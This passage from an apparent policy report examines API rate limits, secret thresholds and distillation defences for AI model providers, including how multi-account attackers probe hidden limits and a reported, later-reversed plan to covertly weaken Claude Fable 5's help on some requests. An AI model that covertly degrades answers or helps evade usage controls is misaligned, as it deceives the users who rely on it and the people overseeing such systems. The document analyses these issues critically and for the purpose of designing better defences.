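| 8 or more | 14 | 2 weeks |

If fraudulent accounts cost $5 each, an attacker can buy eight for $40. An honest company has one account that its products depend on, and it can't risk losing that account even once. The fourth premise therefore looks wrong for thresholds of this kind, because secrecy is nearly impossible for honest customers to overcome but cheap for attackers.

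Large attackers can also test many possible limits at once by using a different account for each. With 99 accounts, they can test 100, 200, 300 and so on up to 9,900 on the first day. On the second day, they can test the 99 values between the highest one that was allowed and the next one up. The proxy networks behind the reported distillation campaigns could easily do this. Anthropic calls these networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one that Anthropic bans.

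Unreliable results slow an attacker's search for the threshold. If each trial gives the right result only three times in four, it yields about a fifth as much information as a trial that is always right, and the attacker needs at least about 70 trials on average to be nearly certain. The provider can make results unreliable by acting on only some of the accounts that cross the threshold, but the accounts it spares keep collecting answers from the API.

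**Random thresholds** give attackers no single number to find. Suppose the provider draws a new threshold for each account every day, anywhere from 500 to 1,500 requests, and closes accounts that cross it. An attacker who wants to keep every account has to stop at 500, half of what a fixed threshold of 1,000 would allow. A published threshold of 500 would limit this attacker just as much. An honest customer who sends 800 requests on one busy day would certainly lose the account under the published threshold and would have a 30% chance of losing it under the random one, which is still a serious risk.

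Attackers with cheap accounts may also prefer to take the risk. At 1,000 requests a day, half the accounts close each day, which costs an average of $2.50 per account. The attacker gets 500 extra answers per account, at half a cent each. If the API only refuses further requests until the next day, the attacker can keep sending them until it does and collect an average of 1,000 answers a day. A random threshold therefore adds little protection unless crossing it has a lasting and expensive consequence.

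**Delayed enforcement** slows each trial. If the provider waits a week before it closes an account, 14 trials in sequence take more than three months, and the attacker may struggle to tell which of the week's actions caused the closure. But one account at 60 requests per minute can collect over 600,000 answers in that week. Delay seems better suited to cases where the answers are worth little by themselves, such as when attempts to get prohibited output are failing and the provider is studying the method.

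### Kerckhoffs's principle and Swire's model

Computer security experts have long distrusted secret defences. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. Replacing a stolen key is much quicker than replacing a whole system.

Kerckhoffs's principle warns against designs that fail once an opponent knows how they work, but it doesn't require anyone to publish everything. A threshold with 10,000 possible values makes a very poor key because it has about 13 bits of secrecy, while modern encryption keys usually have at least 128. A threshold drawn separately for each account is somewhat closer to a key, because the provider can publish the method without revealing any account's threshold.

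Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) tried to explain why this tradition conflicts with military practice. Computer experts say "there is no security through obscurity," while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships." In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, a message announcing the article, Swire asked how disclosure could both improve and harm security.

In Swire's model, disclosure can help attackers, defenders, both or neither. A hidden defence works best against a first attack. It loses value if attackers strike many times, learn from each attempt and share what they learn, but the defender can restore some of that value by changing the defence. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) points out that the model has only rankings of high and low, not numbers. Those rankings are enough to distinguish a quota from a suspicion signal.

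| Factor | Quota | Suspicion signal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | High | High |
| What each attempt teaches | High, because the refusal marks the limit | Low, if the provider responds quietly |
| Communication between attackers | High, especially when one party runs all the accounts | High |
| Ease of changing the defence | High for the provider, but honest customers must adapt too | Moderate |
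| Value of secrecy | Low | Often substantial |

Swire discusses surveillance as a case where secrecy greatly helps the defender, because people under surveillance learn little from each encounter. A detector that examines traffic for signs of distillation is similar until the provider bans an account, which shows the user that something exposed them.

Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, was among the security specialists who objected at the time, rejecting Swire's conclusion that computer security and physical security do not necessarily differ. People notice when someone steals a chair, but they may never know that someone has broken into their computer. This difference also matters for hidden limits, though there the customer is the one who may not notice. Customers can see that a request was refused, but they may not notice for months that answers have been secretly made worse.

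Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected to treating disclosure as all or nothing, because its supporters don't ask for every detail. This reply is the most useful one for API providers, who can publish their quotas and say that they also look for coordinated accounts, while keeping the exact signals secret.

Companies may also keep limits secret for reasons other than security. Swire's later article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats the effect of disclosure on security as largely independent of its effect on competition. A company might hide its quotas to keep customers from comparing them with a rival's, or because a vague promise is easier to change. These are ordinary commercial motives, but they give the public no reason to think that the secrecy prevents abuse.

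### The price of opacity

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when an organisation hides a rule that people are trying to satisfy. Its main example is a bank that approves or refuses loans. Applicants can change some of the features the bank examines, such as by opening more credit cards, but each change takes money or effort. A bank that expects these changes can set a stricter rule, so that the right applicants pass after everyone has adjusted.

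If the bank hides the rule, applicants estimate it from what happened to people they know, then adjust to their estimate. The *price of opacity* is the bank's error rate in this situation minus its error rate when applicants know the rule:

```
price of opacity = error with a hidden rule − error with a published rule
```

A positive price means the bank makes more mistakes by keeping the secret. A small misunderstanding can cause many more mistakes, as an invented example shows. Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, those with 50 or more will repay, and anyone can raise their score by up to 10 points. The bank requires 60. If it publishes this threshold, everyone from 50 to 60 moves up to 60, and the bank makes no mistakes.

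Now suppose the bank hides the rule and applicants believe the requirement is 58. Those with scores from 50 to 58 raise them to 58 and fail. Those with scores from 58 to 60 think they already qualify, so they do nothing and also fail. The estimate is wrong about only 2% of the population, but the bank wrongly refuses 10%.

Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose result changes the *enlargement set*. They proved that everyone in this set would pass under a published rule and fails under a hidden one. Some of them may not deserve to pass, and there the secrecy corrects a mistake. But those corrections can't exceed the errors the bank would have made with a published rule. The price is therefore certain to be positive when

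```
share of people in the enlargement set > 2 × error with a published rule
```

Secrecy can also reduce error. If the bank in the example had mistakenly required 55, everyone from 45 upwards could pass, including 5% of the population who won't repay. If applicants believed the requirement was 57, those from 45 to 47 would give up, and the error would fall to 3%. However, in experiments that included a large set of real loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy can increase error substantially. It can also disproportionately harm applicants with few social connections, who have fewer results to learn from.

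The result supports publishing quotas. Honest API customers are like applicants who will gladly adjust if they know the rule, and a small company with one account is like an applicant with few connections. An operator of thousands of accounts can learn from far more outcomes than either.

The bank model applies less well to suspicion signals, because the bank has a rule that still works after people adapt to it. A provider may have no such rule for distillation. If its best signal is a shared payment card, publishing that signal could make it useless within a day, with nothing comparable to replace it. The model also assumes that the bank can't predict how applicants will misjudge the rule. If it can, the usual methods for designing a robust rule work again.

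### Limits that changed without clear notice

The best-known disputes about hidden limits concern subscriptions, and the companies' reasons had more to do with capacity and cost than with attackers.

In mid-July 2025 many Claude Code subscribers began to reach their limits much sooner than before. Brandom (2025), in *Anthropic tightens usage limits for Claude Code*, reported for TechCrunch that heavy users on the $200-a-month Max plan seemed most affected. They saw only a message that they had reached the limit and the time it would reset. Anthropic had not announced a change, so some suspected that it had downgraded their plans or was miscounting their usage.

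Anthropic told TechCrunch only that it was working on slow response times, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic appears to tighten the usage limits for Claude code*. The limits already varied with server load, which made a deliberate change even harder to recognise. SiliconANGLE's *Claude users experienced unannounced usage limit reductions* (2025) noted that the complaints also coincided with more than half a dozen service disruptions in one week.

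Anthropic gave a fuller explanation on 28 July, when it announced weekly limits a month in advance. In the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect less than 5% of subscribers. It said that some people ran Claude Code continuously, and that one user on a $200 plan had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model usage. Such heavy use is a good reason to have a limit, but it doesn't explain why subscribers should have to discover one by reaching it. Anthropic's advance notice suggests that secrecy wasn't necessary.

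In May 2026 Anthropic publicly announced that it had doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code for Pro and Max subscribers, stopped reducing them at peak hours, and raised API limits for its Opus models. It credited a deal for the computing capacity of a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026).

A public announcement can still confuse people. On 29 August 2026, Anthropic said that it would permanently raise the standard weekly limits in Claude Code by 25% from 14 September for its Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans. But a temporary 50% increase was already in force, so subscribers' limits were about to fall by about 17% (from 150 to 125, if the standard limit was 100). Reece (2026), a software developer, had to read the announcement several times before realising it was bad news.

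Anthropic did disclose the cut. paddo (2026), in *The Raise That Is a Cut*, checked the original posts and found both figures in the same thread with the same timestamp, contrary to reports that Anthropic had added the second figure after complaints. The temporary increase had lasted four months, as Anthropic moved its end date from 13 July to 19 July, then 31 August, then 13 September. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Claude Code May July 2026 weekly limits promotion* said that limits would return to standard levels after 19 July. By September, most subscribers probably thought of 150 as normal.

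The announcement gave only percentages, and paddo could find no figures for any plan under the new limits, so subscribers knew the percentage change but not the limits themselves. paddo also argues that on a subscription the limit is effectively the price, because it determines how much people get for a fixed fee. On this view, a quiet cut resembles a quiet price rise, and the case for notice doesn't depend on security.

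Unpredictable limits can annoy people even when the changes are generous. The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026) collected complaints from the week in August when OpenAI restored a five-hour cap for ChatGPT Plus subscribers, having removed it earlier in the summer. One person had saved most of a week's allowance when an unexpected early reset made the saving pointless. These are selected complaints from online forums, so they don't show how common the problem is.

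### Quotas that depend on everyone's traffic

Some APIs have no fixed limit to publish. In 2024 Google introduced dynamic shared quota for Gemini models on its cloud platform. Google divides each model's available capacity in a region among incoming requests, and customers receive a 429 error when capacity runs short. Google presents this as a convenience because customers no longer have to apply for a higher quota. Customers who need certainty can pay for reserved capacity.

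Suppose a model has capacity for 10 million text tokens per minute and ten customers each want 2 million. Each may get about 1 million. An hour later only three customers are active, and each gets the full 2 million. The same program can therefore fail in the morning and work at noon, even though neither its owner nor Google has changed anything. By late 2025 Google had added tiers based on spending. Each tier has a published baseline of text tokens per minute, and customers can exceed it when there is spare capacity. This seems a sensible compromise, because customers can plan around the baseline and still benefit from quiet periods.

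A dynamic quota isn't deceptive if the provider explains that it varies. But, like fair scheduling, it doesn't set a query budget. It also makes targeted restrictions easy to hide, because a customer who receives more 429 errors can't tell whether the service is busy or the provider has singled them out. Separate error types for reduced capacity and abnormal usage, as in the IETF draft on rate-limit headers, would remove this doubt.

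The draft allows servers to advertise their quotas but doesn't require it. Polli and colleagues suggest that a server might send the headers only when a caller has almost used up its quota.

### Secretly worse answers

The most controversial kind of secrecy is altering the answers themselves. In their September 2026 advisory on distillation, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American AI companies "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers to reduce what the distillers gain. This is appealing because a banned attacker opens another account within hours, while one who receives slightly flawed answers may keep paying for them and train a worse model.

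This works only if the attacker doesn't notice, and the same advisory reports that the Chinese companies already use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures. A simple test can be enough. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of a set of test questions correctly, and the altered version answers 70%. About 160 questions are enough to detect the drop nine times out of ten, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the alteration lowers the score only to 78%, the attacker needs about 3,500 questions, which cost $70 at two cents each. A subtler alteration is harder to detect, but it probably also does less damage to the attacker's copy. The altered answers that Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested did little harm to the student model.

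Honest customers have more to lose from secret limits. In the earlier example of linked accounts, the provider's method also linked nearly 10,000 honest ones. If the provider secretly worsened the answers for the whole group, those customers would receive bad answers without knowing it. A program can respond to a refusal by trying another model or alerting its owner, but it will store a subtly wrong answer, send it to a customer or build it into software. The provider also learns less about its mistakes, because people rarely appeal against a restriction they can't see.

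Researchers are especially likely to be affected. Someone who evaluates a model may open a new account and send thousands of varied test questions as fast as the limits allow, which looks a lot like distillation. Altered answers would then make the published results wrong, including results about the model's safety. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that distillation is also common in legitimate research. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum says this makes it particularly hard to act against abuse without discouraging legitimate uses.

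Anthropic tried a hidden restriction of this kind when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, though for a different purpose. It wanted to avoid helping other companies develop the most advanced AI models. The original system card, a document describing the model's safety measures, said that Fable 5 would be less effective on such requests and that the restriction would "not be visible to the user". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes this passage and reports that the methods included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. The safeguards against distillation, by contrast, were visible from the start.

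Anthropic estimated that the hidden restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the backlash came within hours. Some of it came from safety experts who usually agree with the company. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) described the problem for a small software business that trains its own models. After a bad answer, a developer could no longer tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden policy had taken effect. The restriction may have affected almost none of Ready's requests, but any bad answer could now raise this doubt.

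Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day and apologised. Its explanation, which appears in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), is one of the better arguments for secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false alarms. Anthropic still called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false alarms after the change.

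More people may therefore have a harmless request flagged after the change, but they know when it happens and can do something about it. The revised *System Card* (2026) from Anthropic says that flagged requests in the company's apps go to an Opus model and the user receives a notice. On the API, the request fails by default and the response gives a category for the refusal. The response need not reveal which words or patterns triggered the classifier.

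A provider can take the same approach against distillers by openly refusing requests or withholding the model's reasoning while keeping its detection methods secret. Anthropic's October defences did both and, by the company's account, sharply reduced the reasoning that distillers extract. Given that result and the weak performance of altered answers in published tests, the agencies' recommendation seems hard to justify for any account that might belong to an honest customer. It is easier to defend for an account that the provider has firmly tied to a known campaign and could otherwise have closed.

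### Measuring hidden limits from outside

Outsiders can sometimes find a hidden limit by testing it. Websites are supposed to restrict failed logins so that attackers can't guess passwords, but few publish their rules. In *A Measurement Study of Authentication Rate-Limiting Mechanisms of Modern Websites* (2018), Lu, Zhang and colleagues inferred these rules by sending failed login attempts and observing the responses. Of the 182 popular American websites they could analyse, 131 (72%) allowed frequent failed attempts.

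Attackers could have run the same test, so the secrecy did little to protect those websites. Until the study, it also kept users from learning that the protection they assumed they had was often missing.

People can also pool their observations. Ghalme and colleagues describe a project in Germany that collected data from volunteers to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. Subscribers to an AI service could compare how much they used before each refusal. This would help them tell a general cut in limits from an error on one account, though differences in plans, models and server load would make the comparison less reliable.

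Testing a published API limit is cheap by comparison. At Claude Opus 5.5 prices, using up one minute's output allowance on the entry tier costs $8. Repeating the test every hour for a week would cost $1,344, well above the tier's monthly spend cap of $500, so occasional checks are more realistic.

A suspicion threshold is much riskier to test, because the researcher may lose the account or break the provider's terms. Providers could reduce this risk by giving approved researchers test accounts that can safely exceed a threshold. But even an accurate measurement of a hidden limit is only partly useful. A researcher who finds that refusals begin at 40 requests per minute can report a fault if the provider promised 60. If the provider promised no specific rate, 40 may be a fault, an unannounced reduction or exactly what the provider intended.

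## Setting the numbers and responding when they are exceeded

A provider that publishes a rate limit has to choose the number and decide what happens when a customer exceeds it. Both decisions are difficult on AI services because a small share of customers sends most of the traffic, and those customers can look like attackers.

### Choosing a limit when a few customers dominate

*ServeGen* (2025), a study of Alibaba Cloud's model service, examined 2,412 clients of one model over 48 hours. The top 29 clients sent 90% of the requests, on average about 740 times as many per client as the others. For a reasoning model with 25,913 clients, the top ten sent half of the requests.

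Usage is less concentrated among individual users of a single product. Hollick reports in *The asymmetry of token consumption* that the top 10% of users of Cursor, a programming tool, consumed nearly two-thirds of all text tokens over four weeks. Per person, that is about 18 times as much as the other 90% consumed.

The largest customers use an enormous number of tokens. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* bases its headline figure on Ramp's spending data. Revenue is only a rough guide to usage, since prices differ between models, but the article also reports that nearly 200 organisations have each processed more than a trillion text tokens through OpenAI's API. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest internal user uses about 100 billion text tokens a month, and that the company found an external user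 who uses more. A hundred billion tokens a month averages about 2.3 million a minute.

An average is a bad basis for a limit when usage is this uneven. In the Alibaba data, the mean was ten times what a typical client outside the top 29 sent. A limit of twice the mean would let an attacker send 20 times as much as such a client, yet it would refuse nearly all the traffic from the biggest customers.

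A better method is to compare how each possible limit would affect an attack with how it would have affected past legitimate traffic. The table uses invented figures for a service with a million accounts.

| Daily limit per account | Honest accounts that would reach it in a month | Accounts an attacker needs for a million answers in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 requests | 50,000 | 34 |
| 10,000 requests | 5,000 | 4 |
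| 100,000 requests | 300 | 1 |

This provider could set the default at 10,000 and give the 5,000 busiest customers higher limits. It could set most of those higher limits automatically, for example by allowing each established account one and a half times its usage on its busiest day in the past month. The few hundred largest accounts should have individually agreed limits, because a thief with one of their keys can use the whole allowance.

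High volume alone is weak evidence of abuse. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of a platform that hosts thousands of models. Most users sent few requests, while a small group sent very many to a wide range of models. The paper suggests that these heavy users may be automated applications, proxy services, model routers or agents. Request counts don't distinguish a proxy service that is a legitimate aggregator from one that resells access to distillers.

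Speed is no better as a signal, because about half of repeat requests from the same user to the same model arrived within a tenth of a second of the previous one. A rule that flagged such short gaps would catch a lot of ordinary software. Running several agents at once is also normal for heavy users. Hollick found that 86.6% of Cursor's most engaged users had started an agent while another was running, compared with 25.2% of those between the median and the 90th percentile.

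A change in the kind of requests a key sends may be a better sign of theft than a change in their number. In *ServeGen*, the biggest clients' request rates rose and fell, but their typical prompt and answer lengths stayed fairly stable. If a key that has always sent short customer emails begins to send long programming tasks, the provider has more reason to suspect theft than if the number of emails doubles.

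Limits based on past traffic go out of date. In the year to April 2026, Nixon and colleagues observed the median answer shrink from a few hundred text tokens to under 100, while newer users tended to send longer prompts. An output limit based on the first month's traffic would have been too loose by the end of the year, and an input limit might have been too tight.

### What a flag can justify

Suppose 1,000 of a provider's million accounts are abusive. A rule that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the honest accounts still produces 999 false flags and 900 correct ones, so a flagged account is slightly more likely to be honest than abusive.

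If *a* is the share of accounts that are abusive, *s* the share of those that the rule catches, and *f* the share of honest accounts that it flags, then

```
share of flags that are correct = a × s / (a × s + (1 − a) × f)
```

The answer depends heavily on *a*, which the provider can only estimate.

| Abusive accounts per million | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
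| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 24,000 | 21,600 | 976 | 96% |

Breaking the same rule could therefore be good evidence against accounts opened yesterday with disposable email addresses, but almost none against businesses that have paid their bills for three years. A provider should do this calculation separately for each group.

The number of honest accounts flagged also depends on how often the rule runs. If it runs daily and its errors fall on different accounts each time, it will flag about 29,500 honest accounts within 30 days. In practice the errors will probably fall repeatedly on the same heavy customers, which makes the total smaller but concentrates the harm on the accounts that bring in most of the revenue.

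More evidence helps if it is independent. Suppose a further check, such as a payment card linked to a banned account, is positive for half of the abusive accounts and 1% of the honest ones. Requiring both signals leaves 450 correct flags and about ten false ones, so 98% of the flags are correct. But if the further check is "runs many requests in parallel", it might be positive for 20% of the honest accounts that the first rule flagged, because they are heavy users. That leaves 200 false flags, so only 69% of all flags are correct.

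How certain the provider needs to be depends on what it plans to do. If acting against an abusive account prevents damage *B*, and acting against an honest one causes harm *C*, then action is worthwhile when

```
chance that the account is abusive > C / (B + C)
```

Suppose stopping an abuser prevents $1,000 of damage. If a temporary lower limit would cost an honest business $100, a chance of abuse of about 9% is enough to justify it. If suspension would cost the business $20,000, the provider needs to be about 95% sure. A flag that indicates a 47% chance of abuse can by itself justify a closer look and a temporary lower limit that the customer can still work within, but not suspension.

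### From delay to suspension

Responses should become harsher only as the evidence improves. The table lists them in rising order of harm to someone who did nothing wrong.

| Response | Evidence | Notice | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Usage near a limit | A header that reports the delay | None needed |
| Refusal | An accurate count above the limit | The limit, the usage and the wait | Support can correct a wrong count |
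| Lower limit | One credible flag | The new limit, the general reason and an end date | A person reviews it within a day |
| Identity check | A flag and an independent signal | What to provide, why, and how long the provider keeps it | Another way to prove identity |
| Suspension | Strong evidence that a person has examined | The rule broken, the services affected and how to appeal | A reviewer who didn't make the decision |

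A two-second delay is harmless to someone reading a reply, but an agent that makes 50 calls in sequence loses 100 seconds. Delays also keep connections open, so a provider that slows down a flood of requests may run out of connections, which makes refusing requests safer beyond a certain volume.

A service can refuse a request and also lower the client's limit. In an example from Polli and colleagues, a service that normally allows 100 units per minute refuses a request and tells the client to wait 20 seconds, then use at most 15 units every 20 seconds, or 45 a minute. The client keeps working at a reduced rate, which the service has specified.

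An identity check can go badly wrong. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) describes a developer named Noah who, in November 2026, tried to complete the ID check required to use Antigravity, Google's programming agent. Google disabled Noah's entire account during the attempt. It later called this a mistake by its systems for preventing account hijacking and said it was unrelated to AI usage. The account was restored within a day, but Noah's post had reached millions of people and a Google DeepMind employee had publicly promised a fix. Most people, as Sharma points out, have only the appeal form. Customers should keep limited access during a check, and a failed attempt should go to a human reviewer before any ban.

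A suspension should also cover only the service that was abused. Another developer complained that a freeze on a Google Payments account had also stopped advertising income and YouTube earnings. Days later, according to *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026), Google changed Antigravity's terms to promise that users who violate them can lose only their access to Antigravity and can appeal. The promise covers violations of Antigravity's rules, so it wouldn't have helped Noah, whose ban came from a different system.

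A stolen key is the exception to the slow approach. Because delay harms the owner most, the provider can disable that key immediately and leave the owner's other keys working.

Wrongful suspensions are hard to count. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million in the previous half-year. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is 10.6% of appeals but only 0.4% of bans. About 42,000 bans were wrong if everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban, and 1.2 million if they were as likely to be innocent as those who did appeal. The true number is probably in between, since operators of disposable accounts rarely appeal and some honest people give up.

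Anthropic's process has several of the features in the table. Banned users can log in to reach an appeal form, and subscribers can usually still export their data, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. Members of an organisation that is on hold can request a review. For API customers, warnings depend on the level of violations across the whole account, so a few hostile visitors to the bookshop's website could cause the bookshop to receive a warning. The notice therefore needs to identify the key and the time of the requests, or the owner can't find the source.

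The law guarantees little of this to API customers. The EU's Digital Services Act entitles users of certain online services to reasons and a way to complain, but Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of the Claude.ai chat service. A business that uses the API probably has to rely mainly on its contract.

### Whether to charge for a refused request

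A request that exceeds a rate limit should cost no money, because the provider refuses it before the model runs. It is less clear whether the request should count against the allowance. Polli and colleagues leave that choice to each service, and OpenAI counts failed requests.

Counting refused requests toward the limit discourages pointless retries, but it can lock out a badly written program. Suppose a rolling window allows 60 requests per minute and a program retries twice a second. If every refusal counts, the window always holds 120 attempts, and the gateway refuses every request until someone stops the program. Counting refusals separately avoids this. The gateway could ignore refusals up to ten times the normal limit, then close the caller's connections for a minute.

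A request that a content safeguard blocks is different, since the provider has already spent computing time examining it. 许 reports that Anthropic charges for such requests only if the safeguard's false alarm rate is below 0.1%. At that rate, a customer who sends a million harmless requests at two cents each pays at most $20 of a $20,000 bill for wrongly blocked ones. The fee matters much less than the failed requests themselves. Still, people reasonably object to paying for someone else's error, and a monthly allowance of free blocked requests would remove most of the problem.

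A provider's own safety checks shouldn't use up the customer's allowance either. In December 2026, subscribers to Google AI Ultra complained that background safety checks were using up theirs, according to TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’*. Customers can't control how often the checks run or how long they are, so counting them towards the allowance makes any published limit less predictable.

### Changing a limit

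A provider can test a new limit without enforcing it. The gateway keeps applying the old limit and records which requests the new one would have refused. A week of records shows how many honest customers would be affected and who they are, but not how they would react. Some programs would retry and cause far more refusals than were recorded, while some customers would spread out their work and cause fewer.

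The next step is to enforce the rule for a small share of accounts. The provider should select whole accounts rather than individual requests, because customers can't plan their usage if their requests are randomly assigned to two different rules. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner*, OpenAI applied a shared allowance for two ChatGPT features first to selected Pro subscribers, with a wider release planned for December 2026.

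A random sample can miss the largest customers. In the Alibaba data, a random 1% of clients would have had a 75% chance of including none of the 29 that sent most of the traffic. The provider should therefore add some large customers deliberately, preferably with their agreement. Even if 10,000 accounts produced no complaints, the problem rate could still be 0.03%, or 300 accounts in a million.

A provider can raise a rate limit immediately but needs to give notice before lowering one. Thirty days seems a fair minimum for businesses that have built products around the old limit. In an emergency, the provider can reasonably skip the waiting period but still needs to announce the change by the time it takes effect.

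Providers should also keep a public record of past limits, with the date, the old and new amounts, the unit and the plans affected. Google AI Ultra subscribers reported that their quotas fell by 40% without an announcement after the reset on 1 December 2026, and they had to rely on screenshots as evidence. With a dated record, anyone could have quickly checked whether the limit had changed or the count was wrong.

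### Exceptions and access for safety researchers

Some customers have good reasons to exceed any standard limit. Anthropic lets them request a higher tier from the page that shows their limits, and directs those who need more than the top standard tier to its sales team. An exception should raise the limit but keep it enforced. It also needs a named owner, a purpose and an expiry date, because thieves can exploit forgotten exceptions.

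Attackers look for generous exceptions, such as the education, security-research and start-up routes where Anthropic had to strengthen its verification. Closing these routes would be a mistake, though, because some of the people who use them test whether models are safe.

Independent safety researchers can trigger almost every rule against abuse, because they look like distillers and often ask for prohibited output. In March 2024, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research that followed established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Since anyone can claim to be a researcher, they suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet applicants, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal process.

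Support for researchers since then has been useful but narrower. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that give selected researchers free API usage, which removes the cost of an evaluation but doesn't by itself prevent a ban. Researchers who need more volume can ask for a higher tier, and those who receive a warning can dispute it. Anthropic's appeals page lists no separate route for researchers, so someone who loses their account halfway through a study may have to wait in the same queue as everyone else. Response times were longer than usual, according to the page.

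Protecting researchers in advance would work better. A researcher could register the accounts, dates and approximate volume of a study, and the provider would have a person review any flag on those accounts before acting on it. An outside body should approve at least some of the applications, because a company has an interest in turning away its critics. The provider can still cap the volume. An evaluation with 50,000 prompts and five answers to each needs 250,000 requests, which take about seven hours at 600 per minute. A distiller approved by mistake with the same allowance would also be limited to 250,000 requests.

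### A worked design

Suppose a company sells access to one language model through direct requests and a batch service. It charges $4 per million text tokens of input and $20 per million of output. Ten gateways share a central count. The limits apply to each organisation.

| Limit | New | Established |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 60 per minute, plus a burst of 10 | 600 per minute, plus a burst of 100 |
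| Input text tokens per minute | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Output text tokens per minute | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Requests in progress | 10 | 100 |
| Longest answer, including reasoning | 8,000 text tokens | 8,000 text tokens |
| Spending in any 24 hours | $15 | $200 |
| Spending per month | $50 | $1,000 |

An organisation becomes established after 14 days and one successful payment, and can apply for higher limits at any time. The tier for new organisations would cover 2,000 replies on one of the bookshop's busiest days, but only about 7,760 replies in a month. A distiller would get at most 2,500 answers of 1,000 text tokens from each new account per month, so collecting a million answers in a month would take 400 accounts. The daily cap limits a thief with an established customer's key to $400 over 48 hours, even if nobody is monitoring the account.

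Each direct request goes through these steps:

1. The gateway checks the request's size and format. It limits failed logins to 20 per minute for each network address and keeps that count separate from any customer's allowance.
2. It identifies the key and the organisation, and confirms that both are active.
3. In one uninterrupted operation, it checks every rate limit, the number of requests in progress and both spend caps. If all of them have room, it counts the request and its input and reserves the highest possible cost. Otherwise it reserves nothing.
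4. A content safeguard examines the prompt.
5. The model answers, and the gateway counts output as the model writes it.
6. The gateway replaces the reserved cost with the actual cost and frees the place for another request.

The design reserves each request's maximum output against the spend caps but not against the output limit. A full-length answer costs 16 cents, so 100 requests in progress reserve only $16 for output. Reserving 8,000 output text tokens per request against a limit of 20,000 per minute would leave a new customer room for only two requests. Counting output as it appears lets customers exceed the limit, but the cap on requests in progress restricts how far. An established organisation's balance can't fall below −800,000 text tokens, a deficit that clears after about four minutes of waiting.

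Batch jobs have their own rate limits but use the same spend caps and safeguards. The gateway checks each item when the item starts, so a customer can submit a large batch without reserving the maximum cost of the whole job. If the central count fails, each gateway enforces a tenth of the normal limits.

| Excess | First response | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit or requests in progress | Free refusal with the limit's name and a wait time | After refusals reach ten times the limit, the gateway closes connections for a minute |
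| Spend cap | Alerts at 50% and 80%, then refusal with its own code and a reset date | The owner can request a higher cap after confirming their identity |
| Prompts that the safeguard blocks | Refusal with a category; the first 100 a month are free | At 20 blocks and over 1% of the day's requests, a warning and a review |
| Signs of a stolen key | The provider disables that key and contacts the owner | The owner creates a new key |
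| One signal of coordinated accounts | The accounts share one allowance of 600 requests per minute for seven days | With another independent signal, an identity check at the same reduced limit |
| Extraction that a reviewer has confirmed | Suspension from the API, with reasons and an appeal | A different reviewer decides within three working days |

The threshold for blocked prompts combines a number with a percentage because false alarms increase with the number of harmless requests. A safeguard with a 0.1% false alarm rate could block 100 of the 100,000 harmless requests an established customer sends in a day, so a fixed limit of 20 blocked prompts would wrongly flag that customer.

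The company publishes everything in the table of limits, how it counts usage, the error codes, past limits and how long an appeal takes. It also says it looks for coordinated accounts and stolen keys. It keeps private which signals it uses to link accounts, how much weight each has, and which words or patterns trigger the safeguard, but it never secretly alters answers.

### Tests of the design

The company needs test accounts that behave like customers and a few that behave like attackers. These tests use an established account with very short prompts and answers, except where noted.

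- **Overshoot.** Send 2,000 requests within 60 seconds through all ten gateways. The service should admit no more than 700. Then send 500 at the same instant, which should produce about 100 admissions. A much higher number suggests that the gateways check and update the count in separate steps.
- **Output overshoot.** Start 100 requests together, each of which produces the longest possible answer. The balance should never fall below −800,000, and new requests should fail until it recovers.
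- **False refusals.** Send 570 requests per minute, evenly spaced, for an hour. All 34,200 should succeed, which would put the false refusal rate below about 0.01%. Repeat the test over a single connection, because uneven routing can cause refusals that a test across all gateways would miss.
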